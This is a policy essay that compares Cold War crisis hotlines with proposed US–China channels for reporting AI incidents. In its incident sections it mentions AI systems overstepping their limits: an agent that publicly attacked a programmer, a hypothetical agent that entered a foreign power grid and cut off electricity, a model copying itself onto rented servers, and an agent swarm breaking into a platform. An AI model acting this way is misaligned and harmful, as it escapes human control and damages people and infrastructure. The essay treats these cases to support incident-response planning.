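American officials usually argue that a call matters most when relations are worst, because a misunderstanding could then do the most damage. The Chinese government instead sees a call as part of good relations, and thinks a government that has just done something hostile has not earned one. In 2001 it held that the American plane had caused the collision and entered Chinese airspace without permission, so the United States owed China an apology. In 2023 its defence ministry said that by using force against a civilian airship,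 the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation.

There is also a practical explanation for unanswered calls to China. Chinese officials rarely speak for their government before the leadership has agreed on a position, so an officer who picks up the telephone in the first hour of a crisis has nothing he is allowed to say. The Soviet Politburo also had to agree on a position in 1967, but the hotline used teletype, so a message could wait until Kosygin had an answer.

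Chinese officials also have a strategic objection. They have compared crisis arrangements to seat belts for a speeding driver, because American ships and planes might operate more boldly near China if Washington knew it could always explain an accident. Schelling described the same reasoning in 1957 with his example of two passengers and their parachutes. The argument is serious, but it holds only if the Americans become more careful when their calls go unanswered, and they have kept flying surveillance missions since 2001.

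Relations between the two militaries later improved somewhat. In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which Beijing had cut back in 2022 after the House speaker visited Taiwan. In November 2025, the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up military channels for avoiding and calming incidents. These agreements are weaker evidence that hotlines work than a call answered during a crisis would be.

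North Korea has gone further and refused to answer its lines with the South as a form of protest. The first line dates from 1971, and in good periods officials have used it for daily calls. The North stopped answering in June 2020 over leaflets that activists were sending across the border, came back in July 2021, and stopped again two weeks later over American and South Korean military exercises. It answered once more from October 2021 until April 2023. Daily calls at least let the South notice the silence within hours. But a government that can punish its neighbour by not answering has a reason to do so when tension is high, which is when the line is needed.

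### The CIA's warnings of 1961

Two years before the hotline opened, CIA analysts listed their worries about a telephone link. Most of those worries can now be compared with what happened.

| Warning | The record |
|---|---|
| An attacker could use soothing words to deceive | No proven case, though Simon and Simon suspect Kosygin's first message |
| A leader would struggle to be believed | Kosygin believed Johnson about the carriers but not about Israel's ceasefire |
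| A leader might be unavailable, or have nothing useful to say | Both happened in 1967: the Politburo slept, and Johnson lacked facts about Syria |
| Secrecy and interpretation would be difficult | Text largely solved both; Moscow revealed in 1967 that the leaders were using the link, but not what they wrote |
| One leader might demand answers the other did not want to give | It happened in 1973 |
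| Moscow would use the link for political talks and complaints | The known examples are mostly American |
| Moscow would use the idea as a lever in disarmament talks | It did so in July 1962 |
| Allies would resent the link | Little sign of lasting damage in Europe |
| It would worsen the Soviet quarrel with China | Impossible to separate from the quarrel's other causes |

The analysts' best warning was probably that an unwelcome question could push a leader into saying more than he wanted to. In his first hotline message of October 1973, Brezhnev wrote that Nixon must know better than he did why Israel had been allowed to break the ceasefire. Nixon could hardly ignore this, and he promised that the United States would not let the settlement collapse. When the fighting continued despite this promise, Brezhnev trusted him less. The analysts had not considered that a leader might fail to keep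 a promise made under this kind of pressure.

Those who expected someone to be tempted to use the link for ordinary politics were right, but they thought it would be Khrushchev. Carter used it in March 1977 to try to advance the talks on limiting nuclear weapons, and Obama's warning about the 2016 election was not about a military emergency either. No Soviet leader is known to have used it to complain about routine American flights or bomber exercises. Having to send messages in writing may have discouraged such complaints, as was probably intended, but the governments have released too few of the later messages for anyone to be sure.

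The analysts thought the most promising use of a hotline was to warn about a stray missile or bomber, but that case has apparently never arisen. The *Liberty* message came closest, but it went out after the planes had orders to turn back.

The allies they had in mind were Adenauer and de Gaulle. France got its own line to Moscow in 1966, which may have eased de Gaulle's concerns about rank. The allies with the most at stake turned out to be in the Middle East. On 6 June 1967 Moscow told Fedorenko to accept a simple ceasefire if he could get nothing better, even if the Arab governments objected.

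## Which proposals for crisis communication about AI resemble the hotline?

The runaway missile or bomber that CIA analysts imagined in 1961 has apparently never appeared, but people who work on AI policy worry about something similar. An AI system might act without orders from its own government and damage another country's power grid or interfere with that country's nuclear command network. The other government would then have to decide whether it was under attack. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that American and Chinese experts think leaders might have only minutes to decide.

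Some proposals for handling an AI crisis would link two governments, as the hotline does. Others would have AI companies report to their own government, or would set rules for when one country should alert others.

### Links between governments

In January 2021, the security researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for autonomous military systems, especially in the air and at sea. They wanted to lower the risk of accidental escalation and make it clearer how far humans had intended a machine's actions. The proposal is closer to the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on dangerous encounters than to the hotline.

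*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) quotes this suggestion in its account of a workshop that the AI company OpenAI held with a research group at Berkeley. Crisis hotlines came first on the workshop's list of measures. The participants thought a hotline could help governments establish "who" or "what" had caused an escalation. The question of "what" hardly arose in 1963. Their example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's radar system first misidentified the airliner and later identified it correctly, but the crew acted on the first reading. Before a government could explain such a mistake, it would have to find out how much the machine had contributed to it.

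The workshop did not design a hotline or settle which kinds of AI behaviour would count as an incident. It warned that a hotline may work only if both sides hold similar views of the risks. Rivals can meet that condition while disagreeing about most other things, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963, when both wanted to avoid an accidental war.

Christian Ruhl argued for a hotline between Washington and Beijing in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), published soon after American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI. He told the officials to look to the past for ideas. When he posted a link to the article (christian.r, 2024), he noted that it built on earlier work on hotlines at Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors and had published his report on the subject in 2023. An idea from the nuclear field had therefore been proposed for AI more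 than two years before the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI incident channel.

The most detailed plan is Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which came after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. They suggest putting the State Department at the American end, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests advanced AI models, and the Foreign Ministry at the Chinese end, working with the country's main AI regulator. An incident would be a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and endangers life or property seriously enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. Messages would contain technical facts without arguing about blame. The two governments would use other channels to discuss clearly hostile acts by a state.

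They argue against relying on the existing lines because the two defence ministries need 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and the people who answer are unlikely to understand AI. The Chinese side has also let political disputes interrupt contact. It left calls unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the collision near Hainan in 2001. ChinaTalk warns that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

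To keep the channel in use, Elmgren and Koh propose routine exchanges, which would make it resemble the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987 more than the hotline. They even suggest an AI Risk Reduction Center with a director from the State Department. Such an office would cost very little to run. The bigger drawback is that a government would repeatedly tell a rival about faults in its most advanced technology, which the 1963 hotline did not require. Elmgren and Koh would make notification voluntary, which reduces this problem but also lets a government keep quiet about the incidents that matter most.

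In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose more regular contact through a standing series of meetings, modelled partly on the talks in which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. The meetings might make a later emergency message easier to understand, but would do little by themselves during an incident.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a military hotline instead. Baptista and Chen describe his proposal, which he published in September 2026 as part of a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use Jiang's hotline to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

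Jiang also warns that automated exchanges of this kind could escalate too quickly for humans to intervene, in which case a hotline could be too slow as well. A message might still stop a second round, while people were deciding how to respond to the first. Another idea from the same dialogue looks more useful for the first round. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure.

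The proposals differ on whether civilians or the military should host the channel. Elmgren and Koh fear that Beijing would cut off a military channel during a political quarrel, as it cut back military contacts in 2022. That is a good reason to have civilians handle stolen AI models and malfunctions. But if Chinese officers believed that an American AI was inside their nuclear command network, a note from a civilian standards office would probably not reassure them. They would want to hear from the Pentagon, where the Americans put their end of the 1963 link.

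The proposal modelled most openly on the Washington–Moscow hotline came on 7 October 2026, when Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, called for a secure emergency channel with Beijing. According to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026), the two countries would use it if a major malfunction, a loss of control over an autonomous system or another serious incident threatened either one's security. The report does not describe who would staff the channel or what a message should contain.

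Cantwell's six-point plan includes the channel alongside mandatory safety standards and independent audits of AI models before release. Congress may fight over the standards and audits for years, but the channel does not depend on them. A president could pursue it separately, as Kennedy's negotiators did with the hotline after taking it out of their disarmament plan.

A similar choice has come up in the debate over talks with China. According to Brookings, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to produce some limits on both countries' AI, while the analyst Paul Triolo thinks they could set up a "crisis management mechanism". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the channel agreed in September would neither restrain AI development nor change the balance between the two countries. That limits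 its value but also makes it easier to accept.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology in California, discusses the talks between Washington and Beijing. The institute also has a project called CATALINK, which it describes as a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict or keeping it from escalating. Such a system would address the hotline's vulnerability in wartime and would also be useful if an AI-enabled cyberattack disabled ordinary networks. Governments would still have to decide when to send a message, what to put in it and how to give the recipient reason to believe it.

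### Reports from companies to their own government

In 1963 each government owned the weapons it might have to explain to the other. Private companies now build and run most advanced AI systems, so a president may know less about an incident than an engineer at the company involved.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a legal duty to report AI incidents. Before releasing an advanced AI system to the public, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose a serious danger, such as helping with a cyberattack. Any later event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and would describe what had happened, its effects and the company's response.

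This definition covers near misses, as the rules for nuclear power do. In 2024 an American nuclear operator had to report that a secondary containment building had not worked properly for eight hours, although nothing suggested an imminent meltdown. Ortega acknowledges that the definition has a drawback, since a company that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. The agency might therefore have to review the documents before release.

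In Ortega's example, a criminal uses an AI system to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The company calls the agency six hours after finding out. The agency warns the grid, and about three weeks later it begins to investigate how the attacker got round the system's safeguards. It can read the attacker's exchanges with the system and test the system itself.

An agency with such powers could check a company's account far more thoroughly than Kosygin could check Johnson's. This would place a heavy burden on companies, which would have to write the cases, open their systems to investigators and make whatever changes the agency ordered. The process would not itself inform a foreign government, but it could give a president accurate information to send.

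### When should one country alert another?

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for sorting incidents. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the law excludes the case, for example because it is military. A few kinds of event then count as urgent even if nobody has been hurt, including theft of the files that make up an AI model and loss of control by its developer. This copies a World Health Organization rule under which countries must report any case of smallpox. Other criteria cover patterns of small incidents, near misses, the severity of the harm, its spread across borders, and whether it can be reversed.

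Each incident ends up in one of three groups. "Escalate" means that it requires international coordination, "alert" that other countries should have information or help, and "discard" that no international response is necessary. The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents:

- They escalated five: cyber-espionage by a group linked to China, which used Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code; sexualised fake images that users made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; and two Russian influence campaigns.
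- They put two in the alert group: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and an AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code.
- They discarded three: an alleged poison plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, the Israeli military's use of AI to choose targets, and an AI company's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

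The criteria can produce an answer, as the test shows, but applying them takes a lot of judgement. The fake images and the psychological harm scored only 3 out of 5 in each category of harm, below the 4 normally required for escalation. The researchers escalated both after treating many small harms as one large one. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

These criteria would be a poor guide to using a hotline. Gomez and colleagues leave out intent because people can rarely establish it in the first hours, and because health officials have to report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. That makes sense for an outbreak, which other countries have to contain in either case, but a government deciding whether to retaliate wants to know about intent more than anything else. The criteria also exclude military cases, which are the most likely to start a war,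 wherever existing law does.

The espionage case was one of the clearest candidates for escalation, but the hackers were linked to China, so an American message to Beijing would have been an accusation. Elmgren and Koh would keep such a message out of their channel.

### Deciding beforehand who responds

A message is of little use if nobody who receives it has the authority to act on it. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask what a government must be able to do in a wide range of AI crises, without trying to predict which will occur. For example, if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, a government would need to know who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency shut the computers down.

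The paper lists 65 such abilities and rates 13 of them against a library of scenarios. Mobilizing the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. All but one of the 13 generally needed advance preparation. The evidence is thin, since the research team assigned the ratings itself and rated each ability at most twice, and the paper treats its ranking as provisional. Its main advice, which would take almost no resources to follow, is to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check which companies and foreign regulators that institution can already call.

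Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in June 2026, argues that neither Washington nor Beijing has an arrangement that combines the technical skill to evaluate AI models with authority over national security.

### How the proposals compare with the 1963 link

| | Who is at either end | What triggers a message | What it would contain | Could the recipient check it? | Main cost |
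|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | The two leaders | An emergency, left undefined | Whatever the leader chose | Only against its own evidence | Equipment and staff |
| Jiang's military hotline | The two militaries | An AI operation that could look like an attack | That it was accidental, unauthorised or under investigation | Hardly, at first | Admitting a military failure |
| Cantwell's channel | The two governments | An AI incident that threatens either country's security | Left open | Left open | Small for the channel alone |
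| Elmgren and Koh's channel | Civilian agencies | An AI incident that requires an urgent, large-scale response | Technical facts | Partly, against its own technical data | Telling a rival about faults |
| Ortega's incident regime | A company and its own government | An event that weakens a safety claim | Events, effects and countermeasures | Yes, with access to records and the system | Heavy duties for companies |
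| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Left open | An "escalate" or "alert" result | Left open | Only with data that companies hold | Monitoring and shared definitions |
| Mengesha and colleagues' planning | Agencies within one government | Left open | Left open | Does not apply | Officials' time |

Cantwell's channel and Jiang's hotline most resemble the 1963 link. Both are meant for emergencies, to keep one government from mistaking an event for an attack by the other. Cantwell's is closer in form because, like the 1963 memorandum, it places few restrictions on the sender. Elmgren and Koh's channel is about halfway between a hotline and a reporting system. Ortega's regime is a reporting system, and Gomez and colleagues' criteria are rules for running one.

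### A blackout in another country

Suppose that an American company rents out AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. A customer asks one to find and repair faults in software for power stations. The agent, running on rented servers in a third country, follows a network connection into the grid of a Chinese province and changes some settings. This cuts off power to 200,000 homes for five hours, but nobody dies.

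The Chinese engineers can see that harmful commands came from those servers, but not whether an army, a criminal or a malfunctioning AI agent sent them. Radar shows roughly where a missile came from, but here the company that built the model, the customer who set the task and the owner of the servers may be in three different countries. When the AI agent in Gomez and colleagues' test attacked the programmer, nobody could identify its operator or the model behind it. If the developer had released the model for anyone to download, the developer might have no record of the task.

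A hotline would be useful even at this stage. The country that suffers the damage knows about it first, so the most valuable message may be Beijing asking, "Is this yours, and can you stop it?" A leader can ask that before anyone has settled who is to blame. But as in earlier crises, Chinese officials may have to wait for their leadership, which "may take days if not longer", according to Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Baptista and Chen.

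The president does not know the answer. He can truthfully say that he did not order an attack and that his officials are investigating, but a president who had ordered one would say the same. The company has the records, but even under Ortega's rules it would have 24 hours after discovering the problem to report it.

Much depends on those records. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 blackouts like this one, 300 are attacks ordered by Washington and 700 are accidents. In 600 of the accidents, American officials get the company's records and send Beijing a full technical account. Washington sends such an account after only 30 of the attacks.

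| What Beijing has received | Ordered attacks | Accidents | Chance that Washington ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day: "we are investigating" | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Later: a full technical account | 30 | 600 | about 5% |
| Later: still no account | 270 | 100 | about 73% |

The first message changes nothing. The full account is very reassuring, but only if it contains something an attacker would not want to give away, such as a list of every system the agent had entered and every password it had taken. Chinese engineers could check the list and use it to lock the agent out. Sending the list is the nearest equivalent to Schelling's bombers turning back within view of the other side's radar. Switching the agent off would prove less, because a government that had controlled the agent all along could also do that.

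In the 100 accidents where the records never turn up, an innocent government looks guilty. Requiring companies to keep records and report quickly would help that government, but a faster line between the capitals would not. For incidents of this kind, Ortega's regime would therefore do much to make hotline messages believable, although it involves no foreign government.

The proposals also differ on whether the blackout should trigger a message. The company's loss of control is enough under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, provided someone has established that an AI was involved. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, officials could argue about whether five hours without electricity requires an urgent, large-scale response. Ortega's rule makes the answer depend on what the company claimed about its agents before releasing them.

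This disagreement matters fairly little to the two leaders, since one who is worried enough can write to the other. It matters more to the company's engineers, who have to decide in the middle of the night whether to call the government about their own product. Without a clear rule, they have good reason to wait until morning.

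## How does the US–China AI incident channel of 2026 compare with the hotline?

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Five days later the White House announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for this. The Soviet Union took almost four months to accept the American offer of December 1962, but that offer was more definite, describing a direct link, preferably by teletype. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent did not explain how his system would work.

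### From the proposal to the summit

In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi discussed holding official talks on AI but did not settle the arrangements. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the July plan to discuss the risks of both countries' most powerful models before Xi visited Washington.

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented his idea as a communication channel rather than a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Li called the talks "not bad", but Chinese officials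 did not say whether they accepted the proposal.

Trump apparently hadn't approved it either. On 21 September, *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026) cited sources who said the decision was his. Kennedy had faced a similar decision before the Vienna summit in 1961, when his secretary of state recommended a telephone link and he let the subject drop.

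The White House published its fact sheet just before 11:30 p.m. on Friday 25 September, as Xi's visit ended. Hours earlier, Kelly and colleagues had described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

### "Super Intelligence" or "AI"

The Chinese government published its own list of results the next day. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026), and the Chinese wording from the English version in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

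| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Regular talks | The two countries "established" a dialogue | They "agree on the establishment" of a dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | They "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | They "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |

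The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese text does not use it. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so both governments probably mean the same thing. But most people who work on AI use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that the system involved was not capable enough to count.

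In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed one memorandum, in English and Russian. The 2026 agreement appears in separate US and Chinese announcements, so there is no common text to settle a dispute over its wording. Both governments announced that they had agreed to establish the channel, but neither claimed to have built it.

According to Xinhua's list, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This may matter as much as the AI incident channel, because officers might use the military arrangement instead if an AI system seemed to be attacking a military network.

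### What has happened since September

Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also expected a direct channel for either country to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models.

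If Bessent chose the words "its models" carefully, this proposal differs from the one of 20 September. That one would cover incidents that threaten national security, wherever they began, while this one would have each country disclose incidents involving its own models. This version could cover a model that escaped its developer's control without harming anybody. Oddly, it would also have required Washington to alert Beijing when hackers linked to China used an American company's AI for espionage, because the model was American.

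Bessent did not promise to slow AI development. The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* quotes him warning that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, told the same audience that cooperation might not resolve every challenge but that "none can be resolved without it".

A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The public descriptions also mention no duty to reply. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) had already found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other.

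Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said this meeting would advance the new dialogue. The South Korean news agency Yonhap, in a report carried by The Korea Times, had taken the promised "next exchange" to be the leaders' meeting itself. It is unclear whether AI officials also held a separate session that month.

The main result Bessent described afterwards concerned weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Elsewhere in the interview he referred only to "major military actions", which is a much weaker commitment. A defensive AI that automatically blocked a suspected cyberattack and disabled a foreign server might not count as a major action, yet Jiang fears that this sort of exchange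 could escalate. The AsiaOne report does not mention the incident channel.

### What opened the window?

No crisis like Cuba preceded Bessent's proposal. The closest event was a hack in July 2026, when an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lim and Kok write that such unprecedented incidents made calls for independent safety evaluations and common standards more urgent. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also mentions that prominent people in technology and politics had increasingly called for stricter regulation over several weeks.

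The hack probably influenced the American proposal. Stanciuc cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Washington intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents in the September talks. But the two governments had discussed an AI dialogue in May, two months before the hack, so the hack cannot explain why they began talking.

Each side had a flattering explanation for that. In June, Bessent said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, according to ifeng's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a Chinese report on one of his speeches. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Neither explanation is good evidence of the other side's motives, but both would have made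 the talks easier to defend at home.

The summit schedule probably mattered more. Trump and Xi had planned to meet four times in 2026, and governments like to have something to announce at a summit. A communication channel costs little and requires no concession on chips or tariffs. In this respect the 2026 agreement resembles the 1971 hotline improvements, which came out of continuing arms talks, more than it resembles the original hotline.

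The drawback is that no leader has had to wait half a day for an urgent message about AI. Kennedy and Khrushchev had experienced such delays and could remember them while their officials worked out the hotline's details. The AI agreement would be easy to neglect, since it is the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, between cooperation against drugs and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta.

### Did earlier proposals contribute?

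The idea was available in Ruhl's 2024 article and in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, was one of the first Chinese specialists to welcome Bessent's proposal.

But this shows only that the idea was circulating. Historians can follow the telephone proposal of 1961 through the government because the State Department later published McGhee's memorandum. The comparable papers for 2026, if they exist, are still in government files. Bessent's staff could have read Ruhl's article, heard about the Brookings talks, or remembered that Washington and Moscow had a hotline. The last possibility is hard to rule out, since newspapers were soon calling the proposal a hotline or a red telephone.

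The September announcements suggest that the negotiators made limited use of the research. If they had worked from a detailed plan, they might have announced at least which office would answer. But the two governments may have settled such points privately, or left them for later to have the announcement ready for the summit.

### The two agreements side by side

| | Hotline, 1963 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
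|---|---|---|
| Negotiators | Disarmament delegates, with telecommunications experts | Treasury and trade officials, then the presidents |
| Who is at either end | The two heads of government | Not public |
| Reason to send a message | An "emergency", with no definition | A serious incident, with no public definition |
| Technical details | An annex of seven paragraphs | Not public |
| Duty to reply | None | None announced |
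| Larger dispute that negotiators set aside | General and complete disarmament | Chip export controls |
| Other countries | No part in the agreement, though the cable crossed four of them | No role in either announcement |
| Who may learn of an accident first | The armed forces | A private company |

The 2026 negotiators were more senior than Stelle and Tsarapkin, but they mainly deal with trade. Bessent's involvement still makes some sense, because he sees his Chinese counterparts regularly and has Trump's attention, which McGhee never had with Kennedy. In June, Bessent had also described himself as a key figure in American AI policy and the lead official on economic relations with China. But the same people are also negotiating tariffs, so a trade dispute could interrupt the channel if they end up running it. A separate office would be safer.

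Leaving "emergency" undefined did little harm in 1963 because each leader could decide when to write to the other. An alert system needs a clearer threshold, because a government that has promised to report accidents involving its own models has to know which accidents count, and so do the companies that will discover them. If the Hugging Face attack had hit a Chinese platform instead, American officials would have had to decide whether it was serious enough to report, and they could have argued either way from the public wording.

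The missing technical annex matters less than it would have in 1963, when Washington and Moscow had to choose a cable route and exchange teleprinters. According to Sun, the new channel needs designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. These are mostly decisions about people, though sensitive details would still need a secure connection.

It is also too early to call the officials slow. In 1963 the US and Soviet governments signed a memorandum 76 days after Moscow accepted the idea, and opened the link 71 days later. On the same timetable, counted from 25 September 2026, the US and China would reach a detailed agreement on 10 December and have a working channel on 19 February 2027. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be a natural occasion to announce an agreement.

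Setting the chip dispute aside seems to have worked so far. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The leaders still met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips and export controls remained. But a summit is an easier test than a crisis, because both leaders wanted it to go well.

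A purely bilateral channel suits Trump. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. American allies have less reason than Adenauer and de Gaulle did to fear a private bargain over their territory, but they have a practical reason to want information. An AI agent running on servers in one country can cause damage in another, and neither country has to be China or the United States. An alert sent only to Beijing would not help a third government whose hospitals were affected.

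### Companies have the information

Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks an incident channel is easily achievable. He told Lim and Kok that the question is whether the two governments will use it effectively. Lim and Kok point out that private companies are not part of it. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei had reported that Washington would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The AI passages in the September announcements contain nothing about this.

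Suppose that an American company's AI agent causes serious damage in China. A useful warning has to pass four stages, with invented probabilities in parentheses: the company notices (0.8), it tells Washington (0.6), Washington decides to tell Beijing (0.5), and a Chinese official with some authority answers (0.7). The chance of passing all four is about 17 percent. If Beijing always answered, the chance would rise to 24 percent. If Beijing's probability stayed at 0.7 but companies told Washington nine times out of ten, it would rise to about 25 percent.

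Other numbers would change the order. But in this example, even a perfect channel between the capitals would fail most of the time, because most of the losses happen before anyone tries to use it. This was less of a problem in 1963, because a government that lost control of a bomber would normally hear about it from its own air force.

### Will anyone use it?

China has left American calls unanswered in several crises, which supports the sceptics. Lim and Kok find it unclear how the new system would do better, and Chinese officials would probably still have to wait for their leaders to agree on a position.

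Most of the failed calls were American attempts to talk after a clash for which Beijing blamed the United States. The AI channel may work better because, as Bessent described it in November, the country whose model caused the trouble sends the alert. If an American model failed, China would only have to receive a warning, which is easier than discussing blame for a collision, and it could act on the warning without replying. A failure of a Chinese model would be harder to handle, because Beijing would have to admit it to its main competitor.

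Supporters disagree about how much trust the channel needs. Sun thinks the two countries can set it up without first trusting each other, because they only have to recognise some shared vulnerabilities. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consulting firm, expects nothing substantive until they trust each other. Schelling would have sided with Sun, at least on whether enemies can benefit from a message. Chen's view is more convincing for regular reports about faults in advanced models, because a rival could exploit that information.

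Chen counted the New York meeting as a success because both sides committed to more talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that analysts took a similar view of the summit. It had produced no major breakthrough, but its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. On this view, the channel is useful mainly because it gives the same officials a reason to meet regularly, learn each other's terms and find out who can make a decision.

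Experience with the hotline and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers supports this view, because routine use gives staff practice before an emergency. Regular meetings might also help Beijing in particular decide in advance what an official may say before the leadership has met.

Habits can end when the people who have them leave, though. Bessent said in November that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a future president may not want to meet Xi four times a year. Written procedures and a staffed office would still be there for the next administration to use. The two governments could begin with a monthly test message, sent without warning and sometimes when it is night in Beijing, and record how long a person takes to answer.
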